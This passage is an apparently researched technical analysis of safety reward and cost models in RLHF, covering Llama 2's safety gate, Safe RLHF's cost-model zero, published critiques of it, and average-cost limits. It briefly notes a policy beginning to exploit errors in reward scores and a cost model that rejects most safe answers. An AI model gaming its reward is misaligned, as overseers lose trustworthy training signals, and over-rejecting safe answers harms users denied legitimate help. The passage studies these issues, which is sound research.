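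Precision could be much lower on ordinary prompts. Suppose 1% of responses to them are unsafe, and the gate catches unsafe responses and flags safe ones at the same rates as in the table. Out of 10,000 responses, it would catch 55 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag about 530 safe ones, for a precision of roughly 9%. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, since a safe answer about gardening should be easier to recognise than a safe answer about explosives, but Meta's figures don't show whether it is.

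### What holds the threshold in place

A sigmoid value of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of $\log(0.15/0.85)$, or about −1.73. Training the safety model on comparisons alone would not determine the constant added to all its raw scores. If retraining raised every raw score by 1, a gate still set at 0.15 would be equivalent to an old threshold of 0.06, and many responses that once failed would pass. If retraining lowered every score by 1, the equivalent old threshold would be 0.32. Rescaling the scores also changes which responses pass, because the raw threshold is not zero. Halving every raw score would make the gate equivalent to an old threshold of 0.03, and doubling every score would make it equivalent to 0.30.

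Meta's safety model did not learn from comparisons alone, however. An appendix to the paper describes an auxiliary loss that teaches the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Touvron and colleagues give no formula for it, but any loss of this kind ties the zero to the annotators' safety labels, an approach that Safe RLHF develops more fully. They compared safety models trained with and without it:

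| | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, safe response preferred to unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The ranking of responses barely improved, but the share of unsafe responses scoring below 0.5 (a raw score of zero) rose by 17 percentage points, as expected if the auxiliary loss mainly moved the zero point. Part of the gain could also come from lower scores for safe and unsafe responses alike. The paper doesn't report how many safe responses fell below 0.5, so this can't be ruled out. The final safety model's accuracy matches the right-hand column, so Meta appears to have kept the auxiliary loss.

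If the recall figures at 0.5 and 0.15 describe the same model, about 35% of unsafe responses score between those thresholds. Meta's gate at 0.15 misses these responses, while a gate at 0.5 would catch them but presumably raise many more false alarms.

Because of the labels, retraining is unlikely to move all the scores by a full point, at least on prompts like those in the safety data. The labels constrain the offset less on ordinary prompts, where the gate operates, so the offset may still differ between topics such as medicine and chess.

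A threshold means little on a reward model other than the one it was set for. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) reports scores from about −10 to +3 on a different reward model. After reading samples, the researchers chose −3 as the lowest score for a harmless response. Harmless or neutral responses scored between about −2 and +1, so Meta's cut-off of −1.73 would have rejected some of them.

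A threshold can also behave differently on new data even when the reward model stays the same. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) set a threshold on each of six open reward models to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human helpfulness ratings. The same thresholds kept 26–35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, five of the six kept 46–60%. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, since the two datasets draw their responses from different sources. A threshold fitted to limit the share of unhelpful responses transferred better, and that share stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models.

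### The jump between branches

On an untagged prompt, the reward changes abruptly at the threshold. A response with a safety score of 0.14 fails the gate and receives 0.14 as its reward. If a second response has a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, it passes and receives 0.05, so it ranks below the first despite being slightly safer. The logit and the whitening preserve this order.

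The inversion can happen whenever a response passes the gate with a helpfulness score under 0.15, and refusals often score that low. In one example from Touvron and colleagues, the model declined to discuss the taste of a dessert with a suggestive name, and its refusal scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If the prompt had no tag, any response with a safety score between 0.07 and 0.15 would have received a higher reward than this refusal. Such pairs are probably uncommon, because they require a clearly unsafe response and a very unhelpful one to the same harmless-looking prompt. A developer could remove the inversion by subtracting a large constant from the score of every response that fails the gate, but a misplaced threshold would then do more damage.

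More often the jump goes the other way, and a small gain in safety brings a large gain in reward. The paper gives both scores for several responses to a user who wants "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The responses come from models that Meta trained with different amounts of safety data. The table applies the gate to four of these responses, and the last column repeats the calculation with every raw safety score lowered by 1.

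| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward with tag | Reward without tag | Without tag, safety lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes (1% of safety data) | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Insulting jokes (10%) | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | **0.66** | 0.07 |
| Refusal, then gentler jokes (25%) | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 | **0.48** |
| Refusal with general advice (50%) | 0.94 | 0.41 | **0.94** | 0.41 | 0.41 |

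The first two responses are similar, but without a tag, one gets the lowest reward of the four and the other the highest, because their safety scores fall on either side of 0.15. Lowering the safety scores makes the gentler jokes win, even though the safety model still ranks the four responses in the same order. With a tag, the flat refusal wins whatever the offset.

The tag therefore often matters more than the threshold. The paper's example of an unsafe but helpful response explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.21 if the prompt is tagged and 0.98 if it isn't. The safety label is debatable, since the answer contains little that an encyclopaedia wouldn't, but under Meta's guidelines, leaving such a prompt untagged would reward behaviour the safety model is meant to discourage.

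### Whitening and the strength of the KL penalty

Touvron and colleagues don't define their whitening function. The usual one, which *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) implements, subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, and optionally adds the mean back. Subtracting the mean shifts every response's score equally, so it gives no response an advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation does have an effect, because a batch contains many prompts and the standard deviation includes the differences between them.

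Write $\sigma_W$ for the typical spread of scores among responses to one prompt, and $\sigma_B$ for the spread of the prompts' average scores. The batch standard deviation $D$ is then

$$D = \sqrt{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, dividing the scores by $D$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $D$. Larger differences in average score between prompts therefore strengthen the penalty. With $\sigma_W = 1$ and the same average score on every prompt, $D$ is 1. Adding 3 to the scores on half the prompts and subtracting 3 on the other half raises $D$ to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, which keeps the policy much closer to its starting point.

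In Meta's design, even a constant offset has this effect, because some prompts in a batch receive safety scores and others helpfulness scores. Suppose half the prompts receive each kind of score, the two models have equal average scores, and $\sigma_W = 1$ for both. Adding 3 to every safety score moves the two groups apart and raises $D$ from 1 to 1.8. The penalty becomes 80% stronger for both groups, including the prompts that receive helpfulness scores.

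Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts made up 34–64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, but practically none of the variance in the human ratings. With shares like these, $D$ would be 1.2 to 1.7 times the spread within prompts. Differences between prompts inflate $D$ whether they reflect real differences in quality or are accidental. A developer can compensate for a steady inflation by choosing a smaller $\beta$, and Meta presumably tuned $\beta$ with whitening in place. But this can't correct for changes in $D$, which will vary from batch to batch with the mix of topics and change again whenever someone retrains a reward model.

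### Meta's case for using single scores

Meta tested whether its reward scores are meaningful outside a comparison between two responses. Three annotators rated responses to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, and Touvron and colleagues plotted the average reward score at each rating. They concluded that the reward models were "well calibrated" with human preferences, and that a score could measure the quality of a single response even though the models were trained on pairs.

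This is the right sort of evidence because it compares scores across prompts, which accuracy on pairs doesn't do. The precision figure is also encouraging. If a safety score were the probability that a response is safe, fewer than 15% of the responses scoring below 0.15 should be safe, and 11% were.

But an average can't show prompt-dependent offsets. Suppose the safety scores followed the ratings perfectly within each prompt, but with an offset of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, spread evenly over the ratings. The average score at each rating would be the same as without the offsets, but the gate's effective threshold would be 0.06 for half the prompts and 0.32 for the rest. Such offsets would widen the plot's one-standard-deviation band, but so do ordinary scoring errors. A better test would measure the gate's precision and recall separately for each topic, on untagged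 prompts.

Meta used the calibration result to support choosing between versions of the chatbot by their reward scores, which is less demanding than gating individual responses. If two versions answer the same prompts, each prompt's offset adds the same amount to both averages and cancels in the difference. The offset remains when a gate compares a single response's score with a fixed threshold.

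Elsewhere in the paper, Meta does rely on scores being comparable between prompts. The median and maximum scores fell over successive batches of annotation, which Touvron and colleagues attributed to harder prompts. That is plausible, since Meta had asked annotators to move on to more complex prompts, but different offsets on the new prompts could cause the same decline.

The experiments on HelpSteer give Meta's position some support. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of their six models to pick the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts. The chosen responses had an average helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated responses, made the selection worse for all six models. Part of the variation in scores between prompts therefore reflected real differences in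 quality, at least on a dataset where the human ratings also differed between prompts. Scores from pairwise training seem good enough to sort a large pool of responses roughly. Applying a fixed cut-off to each response requires more precise scores, and Meta gives little evidence for doing so. The Llama 2 paper doesn't compare 0.15 with other thresholds in training, or the gate with a weighted sum.

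### What Meta did next

Meta dropped most of this design in its next major report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained one reward model covering different capabilities and left out the margin, because the margin's benefit had faded as the data grew. Meta uses the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, then trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues. Meta found that DPO needed less computing power than PPO for large models and performed better. DPO uses no reward scores during the update, so it has no scores to gate or whiten. Meta still applies one cut-off across prompts when filtering training data, counting an example as high quality if its reward score is in the top quarter.

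*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Meta, 2025) returns to separate reward models and adds a third, which predicts whether users will react to a response with a heart emoji. Each model scores only its own set of prompts, and the helpfulness and safety tasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The paper uses a variant of the training framework that *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) proposed for balancing conflicting objectives.

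This arrangement resembles Llama 2's risk tag without the threshold. Training picks the best of four responses to each prompt, and one model scores all four, so offsets don't affect the choice. The drawback is that the safety model no longer checks responses to ordinary prompts, which Llama 2's gate did, though imperfectly. The researchers noticed that the emoji model sometimes penalised justified refusals, and they relied on the separate safety task to counteract this. When they gave the emoji model more weight, heart reactions rose by up to 28%, but average safety and helpfulness scores fell.

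## How does Safe RLHF give its cost model a zero, and is the zero reliable?

Meta used safety labels to help set the zero of Llama 2's safety model, but published no formula. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed at Peking University, gives an explicit method. Its safety score is a cost, which rises with harmfulness. Training pushes the cost above zero for responses that annotators labelled unsafe and below zero for those they labelled safe. A later stage trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit, so the method depends on the zero being set correctly.

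### What the annotators judged

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model that gave harmful answers to their evaluation prompts about half the time. In each round, the latest version of the model gave three to six different responses to each of roughly 5,000 prompts.

Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. The annotators then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Since the label didn't depend on the comparison, both responses in a pair could be safe, or both unsafe. In the first round, both were safe in 41% of pairs, both were unsafe in 44%, and 15% had one of each.

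About 200 people applied to do the labelling, and 70 passed the entrance test. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels they checked. In each round, between 27% and 30% of the prompts were unrelated to safety, so the cost model also learned from labelled examples of ordinary safe answers. This is an advantage over Llama 2's safety data, which came from prompts written to provoke bad behaviour.

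### One comparison and two labels

Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. For each pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big).$$

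The comparison term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two costs, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Each of the two label terms depends on a single cost, so the constant does change them. Suppose the cost model gives an unsafe response 2 and a safe response −1. Adding 3 to both keeps the difference at 3, but it raises the safe response's cost to 2, and that response's label loss increases because safe responses are supposed to have negative costs.

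| Costs of the unsafe and the safe response | Comparison term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 5 and 2 (3 added) | 0.05 | 2.13 | 2.18 |
| −1 and −4 (3 subtracted) | 0.05 | 1.33 | 1.38 |

Raising both costs far enough gives the safe response a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe, and lowering both far enough marks the unsafe response as safe. The loss now penalizes these errors, so it is lower for the original scores than for the shifted ones.

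Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too. Each one compares $y$ with an imaginary response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that an annotator finds $y$ more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$, which is the quantity inside the label term for an unsafe response. For a safe response, the label term uses the probability that $y_0$ is the more harmful one, $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the annotator's label already records the result of the comparison.

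The borderline response also links prompts that ordinary comparisons leave unconnected. Annotators never compare an answer about cooking with one about drug doses, but they judge the safety of both against the same 14 categories. This link assumes that annotators apply the categories equally strictly to every topic.

### Where the labels hold the zero

Take a prompt with $n$ labelled responses and add the same amount $c$ to all their costs. The comparison terms stay as they were. Setting the derivative of the label terms to zero gives

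$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(C_i + c) \;=\; \text{the share of the responses labelled unsafe}.$$

The left side rises steadily with $c$, so when the prompt has both safe and unsafe responses, exactly one offset fits best. $\sigma(C)$ is the predicted probability that an annotator labels a response unsafe, so the condition requires the predictions to be right on average, and a cost of zero means that half the annotators would label the response unsafe.

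If every response to a prompt has the same label, no finite offset satisfies the condition. Lowering the costs of safe responses always improves the fit a little, so the labels determine which side of zero the costs fall on but not how far from it. Such prompts are common. In the third round, both responses were safe in 83% of pairs. How far below zero their costs end up depends on the length of training, what the network learns from other prompts, and a small penalty on the square of each score that Dai and colleagues added in the second and third rounds. This distance affects an average cost but not a gate at zero.

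Labels can also separate dangerous drug-dose responses from harmless cooking ones, which centring each pair's scores could not do. If annotators label both drug-dose responses unsafe and both cooking responses safe, the loss pushes the drug-dose costs above zero and the cooking costs below it.

On a prompt without labels, the accuracy of the zero depends on how well the cost model generalises. The model computes a cost from the similarities it has learned between the new prompt and the labelled ones, and the training loss doesn't correct its errors there. This risk is fairly small in Safe RLHF, because reinforcement learning uses the same prompts that annotators worked on, and each round collects fresh labels on the newest model's responses. Within a round, though, the policy moves away from the responses that annotators saw. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict well only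 within a certain range. They used a small human evaluation to compare versions of the policy from different points in training, and kept one that had not yet begun to exploit errors in the scores.

Dai's group released the cost model publicly, so other researchers rely on it well beyond that setting. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. The paper warns that the cost model may be inaccurate because of the distribution of the data, and adds a GPT-4 check on 100 examples. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of aggression in language models, uses the cost model as an automatic safety judge alongside a separate safety classifier.

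*SEDATE* divides each cost by the length of the response before averaging, so its comparison between methods depends on the zero. Suppose a 100-word response has a cost of −2 and a 200-word response has a cost of −6. Per word, the costs are −0.02 and −0.03, so the longer response looks safer. If the cost model's zero were 4 units higher, the costs would be −6 and −10, or −0.06 and −0.05 per word, and the shorter response would look safer. Without the division, the shift would not change the difference between the two costs.

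### How accurate the cost model is

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on held-out data and trained a "unified" model on data from all three rounds. The last row of the table shows the share of unsafe responses in each round's pairs, calculated from the published counts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
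| Puts a response on the correct side of zero | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Responses labelled unsafe | 51% | 30% | 11% | |

The ranking accuracy is respectable for judgements on which raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The classification accuracy is more relevant to the zero, and it fell from about 96% to 85% after the first round. From the second round on, the prompts included attacks the researchers had designed against the latest model, and the model's unsafe answers were probably less blatant. Both changes would make the labels harder to predict.

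The third-round accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe responses as the full dataset, a model that gave every response a negative cost would have been right 88.5% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model. Checking whether the zero is in the right place would require separate error rates for safe and unsafe responses, because a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a cost model that is too strict from one that is too lenient. The reported figures may also be slightly too high, because Dai and colleagues chose between training runs by accuracy on a reserved test set.

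Dai and colleagues also trained a model without the safety labels, using only the harmlessness comparisons from the first round. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, which is close to chance. The costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated them. Prompt-dependent offsets would produce this result. Adding the labels also appears to improve ranking accuracy by about five points, whereas Llama 2's auxiliary loss improved it by less than one.

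Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) also compared the zero with a finer scale of judgement in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which describes a larger dataset from the same group, with 265,000 labelled responses. Human graders rated the safety of responses, with a grade of 3 or lower counting as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between the average costs for grades 3 and 4, as it should. Like Meta's calibration plot, however, this result concerns averages, so it can't rule out prompt-dependent offsets. It's also not quite certain what kind of model Ji and colleagues tested, because they describe adding label terms to the comparison loss, but the formula they print contains only the label terms.

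The labels supply the zero, but the comparisons also seem to matter. When Dai and colleagues dropped the comparisons and used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, the policy gained much less in harmlessness than the one trained with the full cost model. A likely reason is that in 85% of the first-round pairs, both responses were safe or both were unsafe. The labels place both responses in such a pair on the same side of zero but give no direct information about which is worse. The classifier may therefore offer little guidance during reinforcement learning on how to make a bad answer less bad.

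### The objection that comparisons outnumber labels

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that combining comparisons and labels is a mistake. When both responses in a pair are harmless, the comparison term still trains the cost model to give one of them a higher cost. A prompt with $K$ responses has $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ possible comparisons. The paper argues that as $K$ grows, the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero.

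They support this with a small calculation. One response is very safe, with a cost $C_1$ of −0.9. A second is also safe, but annotators consistently judge it more harmful than the first. If $N$ comparisons record this judgement and $K$ labels mark the second response as safe, the part of the loss that depends on its cost $C_2$ is

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) \;-\; K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

The comparisons pull $C_2$ up and the labels pull it down. The two forces balance when

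$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\,\big(1 + e^{\,C_2 - C_1}\big).$$

For $C_2 = 0.1$, the right side is $0.525 \times 3.72$, or about 1.95. Five responses give ten comparisons, so $N/K$ is 2, and the second response has a cost slightly above 0.1. The cost model would classify it as unsafe although everyone labelled it safe.

The example's arithmetic is correct, but Safe RLHF uses a different loss. Its loss includes two label terms for every pair, so a response's label is counted again in each comparison where the response appears. Five responses produce ten comparison terms and twenty label terms, rather than five label terms. Every comparison between the two safe responses therefore comes with a label term for the second one, which makes $N/K$ equal to 1. The balance condition becomes $\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2)$, so $C_2$ is half of $C_1$. Even with $C_1$ held at −0.9, $C_2$ is −0.45, which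 is still on the safe side of zero.

Holding the first cost fixed is the more serious problem, because both costs can move in training. Suppose the second response had a positive cost. Lowering both costs by the same amount would leave the comparison term unchanged and improve both label terms, so the positive cost can't have been the best fit. This holds however many comparisons there are. With one comparison, two safe labels and a penalty of 0.01 times the square of each cost, the best values are about −4.5 and −2.0, which satisfy the comparison and mark both responses as clearly safe. A real network can't set every cost independently, so it may not reach this solution exactly, but the loss doesn't force a safe response above zero.

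The same paper makes a simpler mistake in a second calculation by putting the safe response where the formula requires the more harmful one. It gives the safe response a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61, reports a loss of 12.2, and concludes that Safe RLHF heavily penalises a model that has ranked the pair correctly. With the responses in the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

### What happens when annotators disagree

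Disagreement among annotators could keep the first response's cost at −0.9, which corresponds to a 29% chance of an unsafe label. If 29% of annotators consider the response unsafe, lowering its cost further would worsen the fit. The argument against the toy example assumed unanimous labels, so the objection still has some force when annotators disagree.

Suppose 45% of annotators would label one response unsafe and 20% would label another unsafe, but 95% of annotators shown both would pick the first as more harmful. These judgments are consistent, because people often find it easier to see which of two answers is worse than to decide whether either one crosses a line. But the labels imply a gap of only 1.19 between the two costs, while the comparisons imply a gap of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, so one set of costs can't fit both.

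If the comparisons dominate, they fix the gap at 2.94, and the labels can only move the two costs up or down together. The best position makes the predicted chances of an unsafe label right on average:

$$\sigma(C_1) + \sigma(C_1 - 2.94) = 0.45 + 0.20.$$

The solution is $C_1 \approx 0.33$. The first response gets a positive cost and so counts as unsafe, although 55% of annotators consider it safe. With Safe RLHF's actual mix of one comparison and two labels per pair, the effect is smaller but remains.

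| What determines the costs | First response (45% call it unsafe) | Second response (20% call it unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | −0.20 | −1.39 |
| One comparison and two labels | +0.08 | −1.91 |
| Comparisons fix the gap | +0.33 | −2.61 |

This kind of disagreement is probably common. Agreement between Dai's raters was low, and Ji and colleagues report that annotators applied the harm categories inconsistently. They brought in AI assistance partly to reduce this inconsistency. Developers could remove the conflict by fitting a separate scale for the comparisons, so that a one-unit gap in a label's log-odds could correspond to two or three units in a comparison's. They could also give the label terms more weight.

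The error stretches costs apart, so some responses look too dangerous and others too safe. If 55% and 80% of annotators called the two responses unsafe, the same calculation would give the milder one a cost of −0.33, and a response that most annotators consider unsafe would pass. However, only responses close to the border switch between safe and unsafe. Comparisons also can't raise all the costs at once, because the labels still keep the predictions right on average over the training data.

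### A cost model that is far too strict

Pandit and colleagues also found a much larger problem than disagreement near the border could cause. They ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF's own test data. It gave a positive cost to all 534 unsafe responses, but also to 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with the 84–96% that Dai and colleagues report.

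Other tests in the paper gave similar results. On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the cost model accepted an appropriate answer in only 18 cases, while human judges did so in 221. Pandit and colleagues also had a Safe RLHF policy answer 1,000 of their own prompts. Experts confirmed that at least 714 of the answers were safe, but the cost model accepted only 94, of which 86 were safe.

The model almost never passes an unsafe response, but it also rejects nearly all the safe ones, as we would expect if its zero were in the wrong place. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to the comparison term and an excessive sensitivity to keywords. The comparison term probably did not cause the result on the test data. With 956 of 1,000 responses above zero, the predicted chance of an unsafe label could average the correct 53% only if most of the costs were barely positive, but Dai and colleagues'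 plots show costs spread between about −20 and 20.

Keyword sensitivity is more plausible as a partial cause. In one example, a user writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says it can't be done without a lockpick and recommends a locksmith, and the cost model scores it 0.80. A refusal to explain how to trick officials into revealing government data scores 0.70. If most answers about such topics in the training data were unsafe, the network may have learned to give a high cost to anything on the topic, including refusals. That would be a prompt-dependent offset, which the labels were supposed to prevent. But keyword sensitivity doesn't explain the gap between the two research groups' figures, since both used data from the same project.

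These errors might come from a difference in how the two groups applied the cost model. Several Safe RLHF scores in Pandit and colleagues' examples lie between 0.68 and 0.84, which is narrow given the model's wide range of costs, so Pandit and colleagues may have rescaled the scores. Rescaling would cause errors of this kind if it also shifted the zero, and so would using a cost model from an early round on data from later rounds. Measuring accuracy at several thresholds would help settle the matter. If a higher threshold separated safe from unsafe responses well, the cost model's scores would be informative and only its zero would be wrong. Until someone runs that test, the result is best read as a warning that a published zero may be unreliable with another laboratory's code and prompts.

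### Replacing the cost model with a classifier

To fix this, Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons and trained a classifier on safety labels alone. They fine-tuned the top six layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 2,500 labelled responses, and used the predicted probability that a response is unsafe as its cost. They also replaced Safe RLHF's adjustable weight on cost with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

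To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a policy with each combination and asked people to judge the responses, first on prompts from their own dataset and then on JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
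| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Classifier | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

Changing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses on the paper's own prompts by 11 points, and changing only the objective raised it by 6. Making both changes raised it by 30, more than the two separate gains combined, so the changes evidently reinforce each other. One possible reason is that a fixed penalty works best when the cost model reliably detects whether the limit has been broken, so that the penalty stops once the policy is safe. The penalty would seldom switch off if the cost model scored nearly everything as unsafe.

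The results on the team's own prompts deserve somewhat less weight. The team built its dataset to expose weaknesses it had found in existing cost models, and a single expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the 3,680 examples. The training and test examples come from the same collection, which gave the classifier an advantage. JailbreakBench is better evidence because other researchers wrote the prompts. An outside safety classifier, WildGuard, also ranked the four policies in the same order there, from 53.0% safe to 93.5%. But 200 of the examples in the team's dataset follow JailbreakBench's design, so even this test isn't entirely new to the team's classifier.

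The experiment also can't show that the comparison term caused the problem. The classifier started from a chatbot that Meta had already trained for safety, whereas Dai and colleagues built their cost model on the original LLaMA, which had no such training. The two models also learned from different examples with different labels. Pandit and colleagues trained another version of their classifier on Safe RLHF's data, and it put 97% of the 1,000 test responses on the correct side, but its starting model still differed from the cost model's. Training the same network on the same data, with and without the comparison term, would isolate the term's effect.

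Dai and colleagues' experiment with a classifier had the opposite outcome, but the two groups measured different things. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two responses was more harmless, so a policy could keep gaining by making safe answers safer. Pandit and colleagues counted how many responses were safe, so a policy gained nothing by improving a response that already counted as safe. A classifier may well be enough to enforce a limit but give too little guidance for improving responses on either side of it.

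Without the comparisons, the zero still depends just as much on the people who supply the labels. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to label a response unsafe if it contained anything a wrongdoer could use, whatever the user's purpose. In one example, a user asks how citizens in a dystopian story could smuggle information past surveillance, and the response suggests coded messages, hidden meanings in art and encrypted networks. The annotators labelled it unsafe, and the classifier gave it a 99.4% probability of being unsafe. Many readers would consider it harmless advice for a novelist. A developer who agreed would need new labels, because moving the threshold would also let through responses that really are dangerous.

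## What does a limit on average cost guarantee?

Safe RLHF's second stage trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, the chatbot can give many harmful responses and still meet it if its other responses have low enough costs.

### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues started from a limit on every response:

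$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ from } \pi,$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score and $C$ the cost. Reinforcement learning works from samples, so it can't check everything a language model might write. They therefore limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0.$$

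The developer chooses $d$, and the average cost must be $-d$ or lower. Dai and colleagues set this limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the second and third.

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit. It is a weight on cost that changes during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d\big).$$

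Training alternates between two updates. First, the policy answers a batch of prompts and takes a step towards responses with a higher weighted sum, $r - \lambda C$. Then the algorithm compares a moving average of recent costs with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\log \lambda_{\text{new}} = \log \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost} + d).$$

In the second-round settings, $\alpha = 0.04$ and the limit is −3. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, an average cost of 2 exceeds the limit by 5 and raises $\lambda$ to 1.22. If the average cost later falls to −5, it is 2 below the limit, and $\lambda$ drops to about 1.11.

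Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out the exact solution when the objective includes the usual KL penalty. For a given multiplier, the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ is the usual one for the weighted sum $r - \lambda C$. Its average cost changes with $\lambda$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[C] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(C)\big].$$

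A variance can't be negative, so raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost. If the policy already meets the limit at $\lambda = 0$, the limit has no effect. Otherwise, the right multiplier brings the average cost exactly to the limit, provided some policy can get that low.

### What moves the limit

Suppose a retrained cost model gives the same costs multiplied by a positive number $a$. Dividing $\lambda$ by $a$ leaves $\lambda C$ unchanged, so the same policies are available as before. The condition on the average becomes $a\,\mathbb{E}[C] \le -d$, or

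$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le -\frac{d}{a}.$$

When $d = 0$, the factor disappears, and the multiplier adjusts to offset the change of scale. When the limit is −3, doubling the costs loosens it to −1.5 on the original scale, and halving them tightens it to −6. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, so the limit of −3 may have differed in strictness between the second and third rounds.

In their code, even a limit of zero is not perfectly independent of the scale of the costs. They subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward and add half to the cost, then divide the combined signal by $1 + \lambda$. This is equivalent to training on $r - \lambda C$ with a KL penalty of strength $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda)$. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the strength is 0.1 when $\lambda = 1$. If the costs double and $\lambda$ falls to 0.5, the strength drops to 0.075, which lets the policy move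 further from its starting point.

An offset cancels in the weighted sum for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, but it still affects the value of $\lambda$ because it shifts the average cost by the offset's average over the prompts. Suppose the offset is +1 on medical prompts and −1 on legal ones. In an even mix, the average offset is 0 and the limit is as strict as before. If 80% of the prompts are medical, the average offset is +0.6, and a limit of 0 is as strict as a limit of −0.6 was without the offset.

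For example, suppose the policy chooses on every prompt between a helpful but risky response (helpfulness 2, cost 1) and a cautious one (helpfulness 0, cost −1). The reference policy gives each response half the time, $\beta$ is 1, and the limit on average cost is 0.

| Medical share of prompts | Average offset | Multiplier | Share of risky responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 80% | +0.6 | 1.69 | 20% |
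| 20% | −0.6 | 0.31 | 80% |

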